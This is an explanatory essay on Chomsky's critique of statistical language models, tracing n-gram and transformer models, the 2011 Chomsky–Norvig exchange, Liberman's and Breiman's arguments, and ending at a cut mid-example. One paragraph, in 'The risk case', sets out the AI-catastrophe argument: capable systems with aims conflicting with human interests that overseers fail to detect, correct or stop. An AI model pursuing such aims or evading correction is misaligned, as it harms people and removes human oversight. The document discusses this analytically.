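# The Chomskyan critique of statistical language models, from the 2011 exchange with Norvig to ChatGPT and after

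## What language models and grammars are

The Chomskyan critique of statistical language models is the argument that a system built from the statistics of text neither explains human language nor possesses it. The American linguist Noam Chomsky first made this argument in the 1950s, against simple models of word sequences. He returned to it in 2011, which drew a long reply from the computer scientist Peter Norvig, and again in 2023, about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. People often treat three claims as one under this heading, namely that language models do not explain human language, that they do not understand what they write, and that their abilities are therefore limited. One of these claims can be true without the others, just as a tide table can be accurate and useful without explaining how the moon causes tides.

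### Counting words

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. The idea goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), in which the engineer Claude Shannon studied how much the statistical structure of messages could reduce the channel capacity needed to send them. He treated English as a chain in which each word depends on the word or words just before it. Text drawn at random from a chain with one word of memory includes "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", where each pair of neighbouring words is plausible but the whole makes no sense.

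The mathematics starts from the chain rule of probability, which breaks the probability of a string into a product of next-word probabilities:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

This is an identity. It holds for any probability distribution over strings and assumes nothing about language. The difficulty lies in estimating the factors, because most long stretches of text have never occurred before, and nobody can count what followed them. An n-gram model gets round this by throwing away all but the last $N-1$ words of the history:

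$$P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\approx P(w_k\mid w_{k-N+1},\dots,w_{k-1})$$

Mathematicians call this a Markov assumption, so these models are also called Markov models. A model with $N=2$ uses only the one preceding word and is called a bigram model.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, work through a bigram model on a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", which gives another 2/3. "Sam" follows one of the two occurrences of "am", and one of the two occurrences of "Sam" ends a sentence. Multiplying these together gives

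$$P(\text{I am Sam})=\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{9}$$

The same counts give the sentence "I am" a probability of 2/9, although it never appears as a sentence in the corpus, so even this toy model generalizes a little. But they give "I like ham" a probability of zero, because "like" never directly follows "I". Engineers fix such zeros by smoothing, which moves a little probability to sequences missing from the corpus.

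Most cells in these tables are zero. Jurafsky and Martin also print counts from 9,332 real queries to a restaurant-information system for eight words chosen because they go together, such as "want", "eat" and "lunch", yet half of the 64 cells are empty. Longer contexts leave a far larger share of cells empty. The standard illustration, given in Norvig's (2011) *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, is a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and two words of context. It needs a probability for every triple of words, which is $100{,}000^3$ or $10^{15}$ values. Four words of context would take $10^{25}$. Google once compiled five-word counts from a trillion words of web text, which can fill at most one cell in ten trillion of a table that size.

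Models with short contexts also miss patterns that any speaker gets right. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. The verb is "are" because it agrees with "keys", four words earlier, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. An n-gram model with $N$ below 5 cannot use "keys" to predict the verb, and for any larger $N$, a linguist can write a sentence with too many words between the two.

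### What a transformer does instead

A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Like Shannon's chain, it outputs a probability for every possible next word, and the chain rule applies to it unchanged. But it computes those probabilities differently, and nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer.

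The network first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about "cabinet" partly applies to "cupboard". A table of counts keeps separate entries for each word, so data about "cabinet" doesn't improve its estimates for "cupboard".

The next step is attention, in which the network scores each preceding word for its relevance to the current prediction and then blends the words' vectors in proportion to the scores (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). After "The keys to the cabinet", a high score for "keys" carries the information that the subject is plural to the position where the verb belongs. In principle, it doesn't matter whether "keys" is four words back or forty. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96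 of these attention mechanisms in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in total. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, thinks attention is probably the main difference between large models and their predecessors. In a story ChatGPT wrote for him about ants sinking an aircraft carrier, the model correctly repeats the name of the ants' leader dozens of words after its last use.

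Training then consists of one operation repeated an enormous number of times. The network sees a stretch of real text, outputs its probabilities for the next word, and receives a penalty, or loss, that depends only on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next:

$$\text{loss}=-\log P(w_{\text{next}}\mid\text{preceding words})$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Nobody labels the nouns or programs in a rule of agreement, so if the network learns to track whether the subject is singular or plural, it does so because that lowers the loss.

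The result is a formula for computing probabilities, whereas the n-gram model stored a list of them. Piantadosi says such models have billions to trillions of parameters, and even a trillion is a thousandth of the number of entries in Norvig's table for two words of context. This difference affects how far old objections apply to the newer models. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object that critics infer "can only represent strings" from "trained on strings". They compare this to concluding that people, who learn language from sound, can only represent sounds. They are right that the inference fails, but experiments are needed to show that a given network has learned anything more than string patterns.

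Companies also train the next-word predictor further before selling it. They first use human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Piantadosi mentions this in a footnote as a way to reduce the horrible things that models produce after learning from internet text. Current chatbots also go through extensive reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at, say, a programming problem, an automatic test scores them, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. After this further training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate what a human author would have written next. An argument about the limits of imitating text therefore applies most directly to the initial next-word training, and needs further argument to apply to the product people use.

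### Rules, trees and the speaker's knowledge

Chomsky's own tradition starts from a different object. Chomsky, in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), defines a language as a set of sentences and its grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sequences of words and none of the others. A generative grammar is such a device written out in full, with nothing left to the reader's good sense. Four rules in the format he used, each an instruction to rewrite the left side as the right, nearly suffice for the sentence about the keys:

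```
Sentence             ->  Noun phrase + Verb phrase
Noun phrase          ->  the + Noun (+ Prepositional phrase)
Verb phrase          ->  Verb + Prepositional phrase
Prepositional phrase ->  Preposition + Noun phrase
```

Start with "Sentence", keep rewriting, put in actual words at the end, and the record of the steps forms a tree:

```
Sentence
|-- Noun phrase (plural)
|   |-- the keys
|   `-- Prepositional phrase
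|       |-- to
|       `-- Noun phrase (singular): the cabinet
`-- Verb phrase
    |-- are
    `-- Prepositional phrase
        |-- on
        `-- Noun phrase (singular): the table
```

A noun phrase may contain a prepositional phrase, which contains another noun phrase, so these few rules already yield infinitely many sentences (the keys to the cabinet in the office by the stairs...). Linguists call this nesting recursion. The tree also makes agreement simple to state. Chomsky allows a rule to apply only in a given context, so one can add a rule that the verb becomes "are" after a plural noun phrase. Here that noun phrase is the whole of "the keys to the cabinet", and "cabinet" is too deep in the tree to affect the verb. Agreement depends on position in the tree, however many words intervene. Chomsky then added transformations, which are rules that relate whole structures to each other,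 such as an active sentence to its passive.

A grammar of this sort sorts strings into sentences and non-sentences and gives each sentence its structure. A language model assigns a string a probability, which does not directly indicate whether the string is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about $2^{-55}$, roughly 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. To test what a model has learned about grammar, experimenters therefore compare sentences that differ in one word, such as "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

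People also make mistakes on sentences of this type. Futrell and Mahowald cite tests in which human subjects produced the right verb form 85 percent of the time, but hardly anyone would conclude that English speakers know 85 percent of the agreement rule. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguishes competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations", which includes slips, false starts and lapses of memory. He gives an example of a sentence that follows the rules of English but that almost no listener can understand at first hearing. Its subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". For Chomsky, linguistics is a theory of competence, and performance supplies some of the evidence for it. Text on the internet is a record of performance, so a language model trains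 on what Chomsky regards as evidence for linguistics rather than its subject matter.

Chomsky argued in 1965 that to get from performance to competence, a child must start with a specification of what a human grammar can look like and a strategy for choosing among the grammars that fit what the child has heard. He calls these inborn constraints universal grammar, and the main argument for them is that children supposedly hear too little to learn a grammar without them. The contents of universal grammar have changed over the decades, so a result that counts against one version may not count against another. David Lightfoot, introducing a later edition of *Syntactic Structures*, describes an early period of adding levels and rules, a second in which general principles of universal grammar restricted the rules, and then a search for more economical principles under Chomsky's Minimalist Program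 of 1995.

Machine learning has a broader term, inductive bias, for whatever makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a learner has met only short sentences like "The keys are on the table" and "The key is on the table". These fit both a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it and a rule that the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject. The rules give different results only in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearest noun is singular and the main noun is plural. A learner that settles on the second rule has a bias toward tree structure. All learners have some bias, and the n-gram model has a drastic one, since it can never use anything outside its window. Universal grammar is the hypothesis that the human bias is strong and largely specific to language. Whether transformers have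 a similar bias can be tested.

### The risk case, and the order of events

The quarrel spread beyond linguistics and computer science because language models became central to another argument, about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. That argument depends on three premises. The first is that AI systems will become capable enough, in areas such as planning, research and persuasion, to get their way despite human opposition. The second is that some of those systems will have aims that conflict with human interests, which could happen because training rewards behaviour and gives developers no direct way to specify an aim. The third is that the people in charge will fail to detect the conflict, or to correct or stop the systems, before the damage is irreversible. The linguistic critique bears most directly on the first premise, since systems with very limited abilities could not overpower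 anyone.

In 1957 Chomsky argued in *Syntactic Structures* that no Markov model can generate English, and concluded that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some of the basic problems of syntax. In 2011, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the success of such models. Chomsky replied that the field had adopted a notion of success new to the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". Norvig answered him point by point in an online essay. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in March 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors argued in the *New York Times* that the defects of such programs could not be removed. The article by Futrell and Mahowald appeared online in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in July 2025, and then in its 2026 volume with 25 commentaries. The reply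 to the commentaries is dated April 1, 2026. In the commentaries, Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics", while Lupyan wrote that the models have learned to use language.

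## Chomsky's case in 2011 that science must explain

Pinker moderated the panel that opened MIT's symposium on the evening of May 3, 2011. With only minutes left, he said many people believed that AI and cognitive science were moving towards probabilities learned from enormous amounts of experience, whereas probabilities had played little part in the classic models, including generative grammar. He asked Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky what they thought of this. In the full transcript, MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines* (2011), Chomsky's answer takes up the remaining time and Minsky does not get to reply.

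In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig quotes two short passages from that answer and leaves out the example between them, which concerns statistical work that Chomsky approves of. A child has to find the words in continuous speech, which has no reliable gaps between words. Chomsky suggested in 1955 that the child could track how predictable each sound is from the sounds before it. Someone who has heard "eleph" can guess what comes next, but almost anything can follow "elephant", so a sudden drop in predictability should mark the end of a word. He assumed this was correct until his former student Charles Yang showed that in English the method mostly finds syllables. Adding the constraint that a word has a single peak of stress improved the results a great deal, and later researchers improved them again by adding the pitch and rhythm of whole phrases.

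Chomsky regards such constraints as properties of language that the learner brings to the data. In Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, a verbatim transcript of the exchange, he ends by saying that the successes he knows of all combine statistics with properties of this kind. A month earlier, in the Carleton University lecture *Language and the Cognitive Science Revolution(s)*, Chomsky (2011) said that the role of statistical reasoning in language acquisition "should be a significant area of research", but that real results were still sparse. He objected to the field's having begun to count a close approximation to unanalysed data as a result, not to the use of statistics as such.

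### The film outside the window

In his comparison at MIT, Chomsky said that researchers who filmed bees swarming for long enough and ran statistics on the films would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can. Bee scientists wouldn't care, he said, because they aren't trying to do that. They do experiments, such as making bees fly to an island to see whether they leave a trail of scent. He then said that one could also do physics statistically, by filming whatever happened outside his office window.

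In April 2012, Chomsky developed the idea in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview with Katz (2012) for *The Atlantic*. He imagined someone proposing to close the physics department and feed endless videotapes of the view from the window into the biggest and fastest computer available. He conceded that the computer would forecast the next few moments outside the window much better than the physicists could, but he still wouldn't call this physics.

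Consider a leaf that falls past the window. A physicist can't say where it will land, because nobody has measured the gusts, while a computer with years of film to learn from may guess quite well. But for a leaf dropping straight down through still air, physics gives the downward acceleration as

$$a = g-\frac{D}{m}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $D$ is the drag of the air and $m$ is the leaf's mass. The formula keeps the two causes apart, so anyone can set the drag to zero, put in the Moon's weaker gravity and work out how the leaf would fall there. A computer that has only matched the film need not have separated them, since every leaf in the film fell through air on Earth. Galileo reasoned about balls on frictionless planes, which don't exist, because he wanted gravity without the complications.

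Chomsky often goes back to Galileo. In *Poverty of Stimulus*, a lecture given in Mainz in March 2010, Chomsky (2010) retold Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Two identical balls fall at the same rate. If they are brought together until they touch, that rate should not change, even though they now form one object of twice the mass. Mass therefore makes no difference to the rate of fall. Chomsky doubted that Galileo ever tried this from the tower of Pisa, and thought the experiment would probably have failed if he had, because the world is too complicated. He compared a science of behaviour that stops at the data to physics under the name "meter reading science".

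An example from Norvig, Chomsky's opponent in the dispute, illustrates the difference between predicting and explaining. When the US Supreme Court convenes, each justice shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes for $n$ justices can be written as a formula, $h=n(n-1)/2$, or as a table that runs from 0 for no justices to 36 for nine. The two agree over that range, and Norvig counts them as the same theory. But he adds that the formula is more useful if Congress creates another seat, because it gives 45 handshakes for ten justices and the table has no entry for ten. Chomsky thinks the purpose of science is to find the formula, even when the table would be quicker to use.

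At Carleton he applied this to mental arithmetic. Nobody studies people's knowledge of arithmetic by collecting the answers they give when they multiply numbers in their heads. A model fitted to those answers would reproduce the typical mistakes, and the better it reproduced them, the less it would resemble the rule of multiplication that people know. Chomsky likewise sees text as the product of linguistic knowledge and, as he estimated to Katz, a thousand other variables. He said that with enough data and good enough statistics you can approximate everything in the archives of the *Wall Street Journal*, "but you learn nothing about the language".

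Chomsky wanted a different kind of explanation. "Can eagles that fly swim?" asks whether the eagles can swim, although "fly" is the verb nearer to "can". In the sentence's syntactic tree, "fly" is inside the noun phrase "eagles that fly", so "swim" is structurally closer to "can". Pairing "can" with the nearest verb would be a much easier computation, but Chomsky says no language works that way. A model that always pairs "can" with the right verb in English text reproduces this pattern without explaining it. Chomsky proposes that the part of the mind that builds sentences has hierarchy but no word order, and that order appears only because a mouth has to produce words one after another.

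He admitted in Mainz that a lot of evidence seems to count against this proposal, and said the task was therefore to show that people had misread it. He similarly praised Gregor Mendel to Katz for letting the theory guide the data and setting aside counts that didn't fit. Trusting a theory over evidence that seems to contradict it is a reasonable gamble when the theory has a long record of surprising successes, but without that record it could protect a wrong theory indefinitely. Prediction is the usual safeguard against this.

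Chomsky's better argument for experiments over collected text is that some of the most informative sentences never occur. From "He wondered whether the mechanics fixed the cars", an English speaker can form the question "How many cars did he wonder whether the mechanics fixed?" but not "How many mechanics did he wonder whether fixed the cars?" The thought behind the second question is clear, but English has no direct way to express it. Linguists discovered this by constructing the sentence and judging it, since even a huge corpus is unlikely to contain either question. Researchers can test language models with the same method.

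In these years Chomsky argued only that statistical systems don't explain, which places no limit on what they can do. The computer in his story predicts better than the physics department, and he told Katz that the approach might produce effective engineering. But the 2023 essay also asserted "significant limitations on what these programs can do", as Fortune (2023) reported.

### How a chain of words loses the subject

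Chomsky's 1957 argument differs in that it amounts to a proof about what a model can represent. Norvig illustrates it with two grammatical sentences, "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment" and "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". Swapping the verbs makes both sentences ungrammatical, however many times the speaker repeats "ever".

Now take a Markov chain that remembers the last $n$ words. Once $n$ or more words separate the subject from the verb, the chain has the same words in memory whether the sentence began with "I" or with "She". It must therefore give the same prediction in both cases:

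$$P(\text{fiddle}\mid\text{I never ever}\dots\text{ever})=P(\text{fiddle}\mid\text{She never ever}\dots\text{ever})$$

The same equation holds for "fiddles". Suppose the chain gives "fiddle" a probability of 0.03 at this point and "fiddles" 0.01. It then ranks "fiddle" higher after both subjects, which is right for "I" and wrong for "She". Other probabilities could reverse the ranking, but none can make it right for both. The words after the verb don't help, because the subject is still outside the chain's memory. A chain with four words of memory fails at "never, ever, ever, ever", and, as with the keys and the cabinet, a chain with a longer memory fails on a longer sentence. More training text doesn't help either, because the chain still can't use the subject when it predicts the verb.

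Norvig thinks this is the main flaw Chomsky had in mind when he dismissed probabilistic models in *Syntactic Structures*. The book's more famous example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is part of a separate dispute over what the probability of a sentence means. Chomsky was a little more cautious in a footnote, where he did not rule out a useful statistical model of syntax and said only that he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws.

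Norvig accepts the proof and disputes how far it reaches. For these particular sentences, he points out, a machine with a fixed number of states is enough, as long as it isn't a chain of recent words:

```
start -- I ----> [state A] -- fiddle ---> ...
                 never, ever: stay in A

start -- She --> [state B] -- fiddles --> ...
                 never, ever: stay in B
```

This machine keeps no record of each "ever" and stores only which subject it began with. Each arrow can be given a probability. Pairs such as "if ... then" and "either ... or", which Chomsky used in *Syntactic Structures*, are harder to handle because speakers can nest them inside each other. Each new layer adds another pair to keep track of, so no fixed number of states is enough for every depth of nesting.

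Those sentences require tree structures, and a grammar that builds trees can also be probabilistic. A probabilistic context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability. Suppose a noun phrase becomes "the" plus a noun 70 percent of the time, and "the" plus a noun plus a prepositional phrase the other 30 percent. "The keys to the cabinet" uses each rule once, so its structure has a probability of $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, not counting the probabilities of the particular words. With separate rules for singular and plural sentences, the verb agrees with its subject at any distance. Norvig adds that an ordinary grammar is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Probabilistic models as a class can therefore express whatever non-probabilistic ones can.

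He is right, so in practice the 1957 proof rules out only word chains. In principle it also applies to a transformer, which can take in only a limited length of text. But that limit can now be hundreds of thousands of words, far longer than any sentence a human listener could follow.

However, Norvig's counterexample is weaker evidence against what Chomsky said in 2011. A probabilistic grammar gets agreement right because somebody gave it trees, so it combines statistics with a basic property of language, an approach Chomsky had said could succeed. When Katz suggested that probability might link noisy data to rich mental structures, Chomsky replied, "If you can use it, fine", and asked what anyone wanted to use it for. A network that gets agreement right without being given trees is a much more serious problem for his position.

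### What bee scientists do

Mark Liberman, a University of Pennsylvania linguist who had taken Chomsky's courses as a student, already knew the comparison with bees. Chomsky had used it in October 2010 at a linguistics conference in Philadelphia, where Liberman recorded the lecture on his phone. Chomsky told that audience that nobody tries to find the laws of motion by analysing videotapes of falling leaves. He said biologists study fruit flies in laboratories, under conditions quite unlike those in the wild, because "it's science, not butterfly collecting", according to *Linguists of the World, Unite?* in The Pennsylvania Gazette.

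Liberman replied in June 2011 with *Straw men and Bee Science* on Language Log. He thinks Chomsky conflates the claim that the goal of science is to explain with the claim that its method is contrived experiment, not observation of things in their natural state. Liberman largely grants the first claim, and says that one can read the whole argument in a way that makes it "entirely correct". But he objects that bee scientists don't work as Chomsky says they do.

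Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on bee communication, distrusted elaborate apparatus. He took up the subject because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory tests that bees were colour-blind, which anyone who had watched bees among flowers would find hard to believe. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent each of the 25 days of its life. In 2005 a team glued radar transponders to bees and tracked 17 of them to find out how well they followed the directions in another bee's dance. Liberman suspects that the researchers would have been delighted to track thousands or millions. He thinks that mid-century bee science was held back by too little data, and that observation and explanation each helped advance the other.

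He also thinks Chomsky picked his examples for effect, since swarming bees and falling leaves seem both too messy and too trivial to analyse. Galaxies are messy too, but a 1981 survey of 2,400 of them gave an early hint that they lie in long filaments around enormous voids, which is not a trivial finding. A reader of the post brought up Johannes Kepler, who worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations. Kepler's case supports both sides. He found real structure in observations without doing experiments, which Chomsky's history of science leaves little room for, but it took Newton's theory of gravity to explain why Kepler's laws hold.

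Linguistics had its own example, which Chomsky's audience heard about the next day. William Labov, who shared top billing at the Philadelphia conference, had built a huge database of recorded conversations and used software to measure the vowels. Around the Great Lakes, people had begun to pronounce "block" roughly as people a few hundred miles south pronounce "black". The change covered an area with some 34 million speakers and stopped abruptly between Cleveland and Columbus. A child raised in Chicago by Southern parents will very probably say "socks" the way his parents say "sax". Labov concluded that children can tell, at an early age, that their parents' speech is not the right model to copy. This general claim about how children learn language came from measuring ordinary talk on a large scale. Yang, who had organised the conference, called Chomsky's and Labov's approaches complementary.

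Chomsky's better defence is that some understanding has to come before the statistics. Katz pointed out that biologists do run statistics on sick and healthy digestive systems to find out how they differ. Chomsky answered that they can do so only because they already know enough about digestion to know what to compare. He told the story of an experimenter who, in about 1640, grew a willow in soil that he had dried and weighed, found that the soil weighed the same afterwards, and concluded that water had turned into wood. The measurements were fine, but nobody yet knew that plants also take in material from the air. However, the willow study was a controlled experiment, as were the tests of the supposedly colour-blind bees, so controlled conditions do not rule out this kind of error.

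Liberman's objection therefore succeeds against Chomsky's account of method. On the goal of science, the defenders of large-scale data had more promise than results to offer in 2011. Liberman's Language Log post *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011) compared the new tools to the microscope and the telescope. But *Towards the Golden Age of Speech and Language Science* (Liberman, 2011), from that September, described their scientific use as "mainly exploratory and potential". The Language Log post also includes a 2005 warning from Martin Kay, a computational linguist, about programs that use statistics about neighbouring words to choose between two readings of a sentence. Kay called this an "ignorance model", because the statistics stand in for all the knowledge of the world that the program lacks.

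Chomsky was right that a good fit to a corpus is not an explanation, and a researcher who reports only the fit leaves the scientific question open. Piantadosi (2024) later disputed the charge that language models can't answer "why" questions, but answering them requires studying what a model has learned as well as how well it predicts. Chomsky also assumed there would be little to find, and his story about the film gives no reason to think so. A computer that had to predict how stones, feathers and leaves fall might do best by learning something equivalent to separate terms for gravity and drag. Its forecasts for the same window wouldn't show whether it had, so one would have to look inside it or test it on a scene from the Moon, where there is no air to cause drag.

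## Norvig's reply that language is probabilistic

Norvig, then Google's director of research, posted his reply online within weeks of the MIT panel. He had no transcript at first and worked from a short report in *Technology Review*. Liberman wrote on Language Log that Norvig's reconstruction of Chomsky's remarks was "mostly accurate". Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make language models work with logical rules before he took up probabilities, and he had seen many colleagues make the same switch and none go the other way.

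In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* he attributes five claims to Chomsky and answers each.

| Claim Norvig attributes to Chomsky | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Statistical language models succeed as engineering, which is irrelevant to science. | Engineering success isn't the sole goal or the measure of science, but it is evidence (not proof) that a model is scientifically successful. |
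| Modelling linguistic facts accurately is butterfly collecting. Science looks for underlying principles. | Science needs both facts and theories, and through most of its history the slow gathering of facts has dominated. |
| Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. | Nobody can read billions of parameters one by one, but people can learn from where a model succeeds and fails, and from how it improves with more data. |
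| The models simulate language in the wrong way. People turn a meaning into a tree and the tree into words, without probabilities. | Word chains can't model all of language, but neither can trees without probabilities. A listener has to work out what the speaker most likely meant. |
| Statistical models provably can't learn language, so language must be innate. | The proof, Gold's theorem of 1967, has nothing to do with the task children face. People have some innate ability, but it could be statistical and might not be specific to language. |

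Norvig has revised the essay, so its current wording may differ from what he wrote in 2011. A copy of *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* printed in January 2019 says engineering success is "not the goal" of science, while the current text says it is "not the sole goal". The older copy also says Chomsky is "wrong to push the needle so far towards theory over facts", which Norvig has since cut. In that copy, he thought it "much more likely" than not that people learn language by something like statistical inference, and now he writes only that they could.

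The fourth claim is the least fair to Chomsky. At MIT he had praised work that found word boundaries by combining statistics with stress patterns, so he did not reject a role for statistics in language learning.

### Counting successes and counting abstracts

Norvig could easily show that statistical language models had succeeded in engineering. According to the 2019 copy, every major search engine and speech recognizer was probabilistic and trained on data. Machine translation covered about 4,000 language pairs, and a statistical system was the best for every pair except Japanese and English, where it roughly tied with a hybrid. Norvig adds, conceding that the point may seem crass, that the descendants of Shannon's theory bring in several trillion dollars a year and those of Chomsky's theories well under a billion.

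Chomsky had already granted that the methods might be useful, and revenue is poor evidence about how people process language. Airlines earn more than ornithologists, but we can learn little about how a sparrow steers by studying an airliner. The successes do show that text statistics contain much of the information needed for translation and speech recognition, which was far from obvious in 1957.

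To find out whether science aims at insight, Norvig looked at the current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes. The 2019 copy lists more than 20 articles and three prizes. He judged all of them to be more about "accurately modeling the world" than "providing insight", although he thought each had some theoretical insight as well.

This is weak evidence. Norvig was the only judge, and he warns readers that he may be biased. Some of the titles also name causes, which look like answers to "why" questions. One article traces the dark colour of British peppered moths to a single recent mutation, and another reports that diet drives the gut bacteria of different mammals to become alike. Chomsky had objected to counting a close fit to unanalysed data as success, and finding a mutation takes a great deal of analysis. How scientists spend their time is also a poor guide to their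 goals, just as detectives spend most of their hours on interviews and paperwork but are trying to find out who committed a crime.

Norvig is even less convincing when he compares Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly. In January 2011 O'Reilly, a television presenter, argued for God on the grounds that nobody could explain the tides. Laplace had explained them in 1776 by the gravity of the sun and moon. Norvig says that the remaining questions, such as why gravity works as it does, belong to religion or philosophy, and that Chomsky shares O'Reilly's interest in them. But most of Chomsky's questions are like the one Laplace answered. Someone who asks why "can" goes with "swim" in "Can eagles that fly swim?" is asking for a mechanism, which a scientific theory might supply.

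### "I before E" and the hepatitis patients

Norvig's third answer, about insight, begins with what counts as a statistical model. Newton's law of gravity is one in a sense, because physicists had to estimate the gravitational constant from imperfect measurements. The ideal gas law, $P=NkT/V$, gives a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and number of molecules. Physicists can derive it by treating the positions of the molecules as uncertain, and it gives more insight than a list of where each molecule went. So a model can be trained or probabilistic and still explain something. Norvig suspects that Chomsky's real objection is to models with quadrillions of parameters.

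He then compares a rule that schoolchildren learn, "I before E except after C", with counts from a trillion words of English. The figures are the probabilities that a word contains each sequence:

| | After C | Not after C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE | 0.0014 | 0.0163 | 0.0177 |
| EI | 0.0005 | 0.0041 | 0.0046 |

(Norvig's page misprints 0.0163 as 0.163, but his calculation uses the right figure.) The plain rule "I before E" is right for all the IE words and wrong for all the EI words:

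$$\frac{0.0177}{0.0177+0.0046}\approx 0.793$$

With the exception added, the rule is right for IE not after C and for EI after C:

$$\frac{0.0163+0.0005}{0.0163+0.0005+0.0014+0.0041}\approx 0.753$$

Adding "except after C" to the rule "I before E" lowers its accuracy from 79.3 to 75.3 percent. Even after C, IE is almost three times as common as EI, because of words like "science", "society", "ancient" and "species".

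This example shows the value of checking rules against data. But Norvig also says that a table of all four-letter sequences might be ten times more accurate at spelling and still give no concise insight into how spelling works. A model that gave such insight would need to include sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. Some teachers restrict the rule to words in which the two letters sound like "ee", which removes the exceptions "science", "society" and "ancient", though not "species". Taking sound into account fixes much of the rule, and letter counts alone would not have suggested doing so, which is close to Chomsky's own point.

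Norvig takes a more general argument from the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and describes two cultures of statisticians who study it. Those in the data modelling culture, to which he assigned 98 percent of statisticians, assume a form for what happens inside the box. For example, they might assume that a professor's salary is a weighted sum of publications, teaching record, gender and so on, plus random noise. They estimate the weights and read them as facts about the university. But if salaries don't work that way, the weights may describe only the statisticians' model. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture, the other 2 percent and many people outside statistics, treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function, however complicated, that predicts well on data kept back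 from training. Large language models belong to this second culture.

Norvig thinks Chomsky belongs with the data modellers because he wants a simple model whose parts correspond to something real, and accepts a poor fit to the data to get one. His example is Chomsky's 1981 proposal that a single switch determines whether a language lets speakers drop pronouns. Spanish speakers say "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", while English speakers say "I'm hungry". But English speakers sometimes drop pronouns too, as in "Gotcha!", "Looks good to me!" and "Go for a walk?" Norvig concludes that a single switch is too simple to describe the facts.

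The comparison fits only partly. Data modellers estimate numbers from a sample, whereas Chomsky tests a grammar on sentences he makes up, many of which appear in no sample. But like them, he commits early to a form for the model, and Breiman's warning applies to anyone who does that.

Breiman also wanted to understand the data, and in his best example, prediction helped him do so. A set of medical records covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6 percent of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model, was wrong 17.4 percent of the time, and its weights suggested that measurements 7 and 11 mattered most. But with only those two, its error rose to 22.9 percent, which is worse than predicting that everyone lives. Breiman then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision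 trees, and the error fell to 12.3 percent. To see which measurements the forest relied on, he scrambled one at a time and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for measurements 12 and 17, and using either one alone gave an error of 14.3 percent. The two were so highly correlated that either could replace the other, which had helped hide their importance from earlier analysts.

The opaque model thus led Breiman to better measurements than the readable one, which had pointed to the wrong ones. He advised readers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". This example is the best support for Norvig's third answer, but it depends on the second step. Breiman identified measurements 12 and 17 by experimenting on the forest, not from its low error rate.

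He also gives a reason not to infer too much from a good fit. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and usually many of the resulting equations predict almost equally well but imply that different variables matter. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give four accounts of the same events. Two language models could likewise predict text equally well but handle syntax differently internally.

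Grammarians have the same problem. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books that allow exactly the same sentences. Chomsky held that native speakers, who have never seen either book, unconsciously follow one set of rules and not the other. Quine asked what evidence could show which set they follow. A list of acceptable sentences can't show this, just as a score for predicting text can't show how a network works.

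### Sentences nobody has said before

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky gave two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
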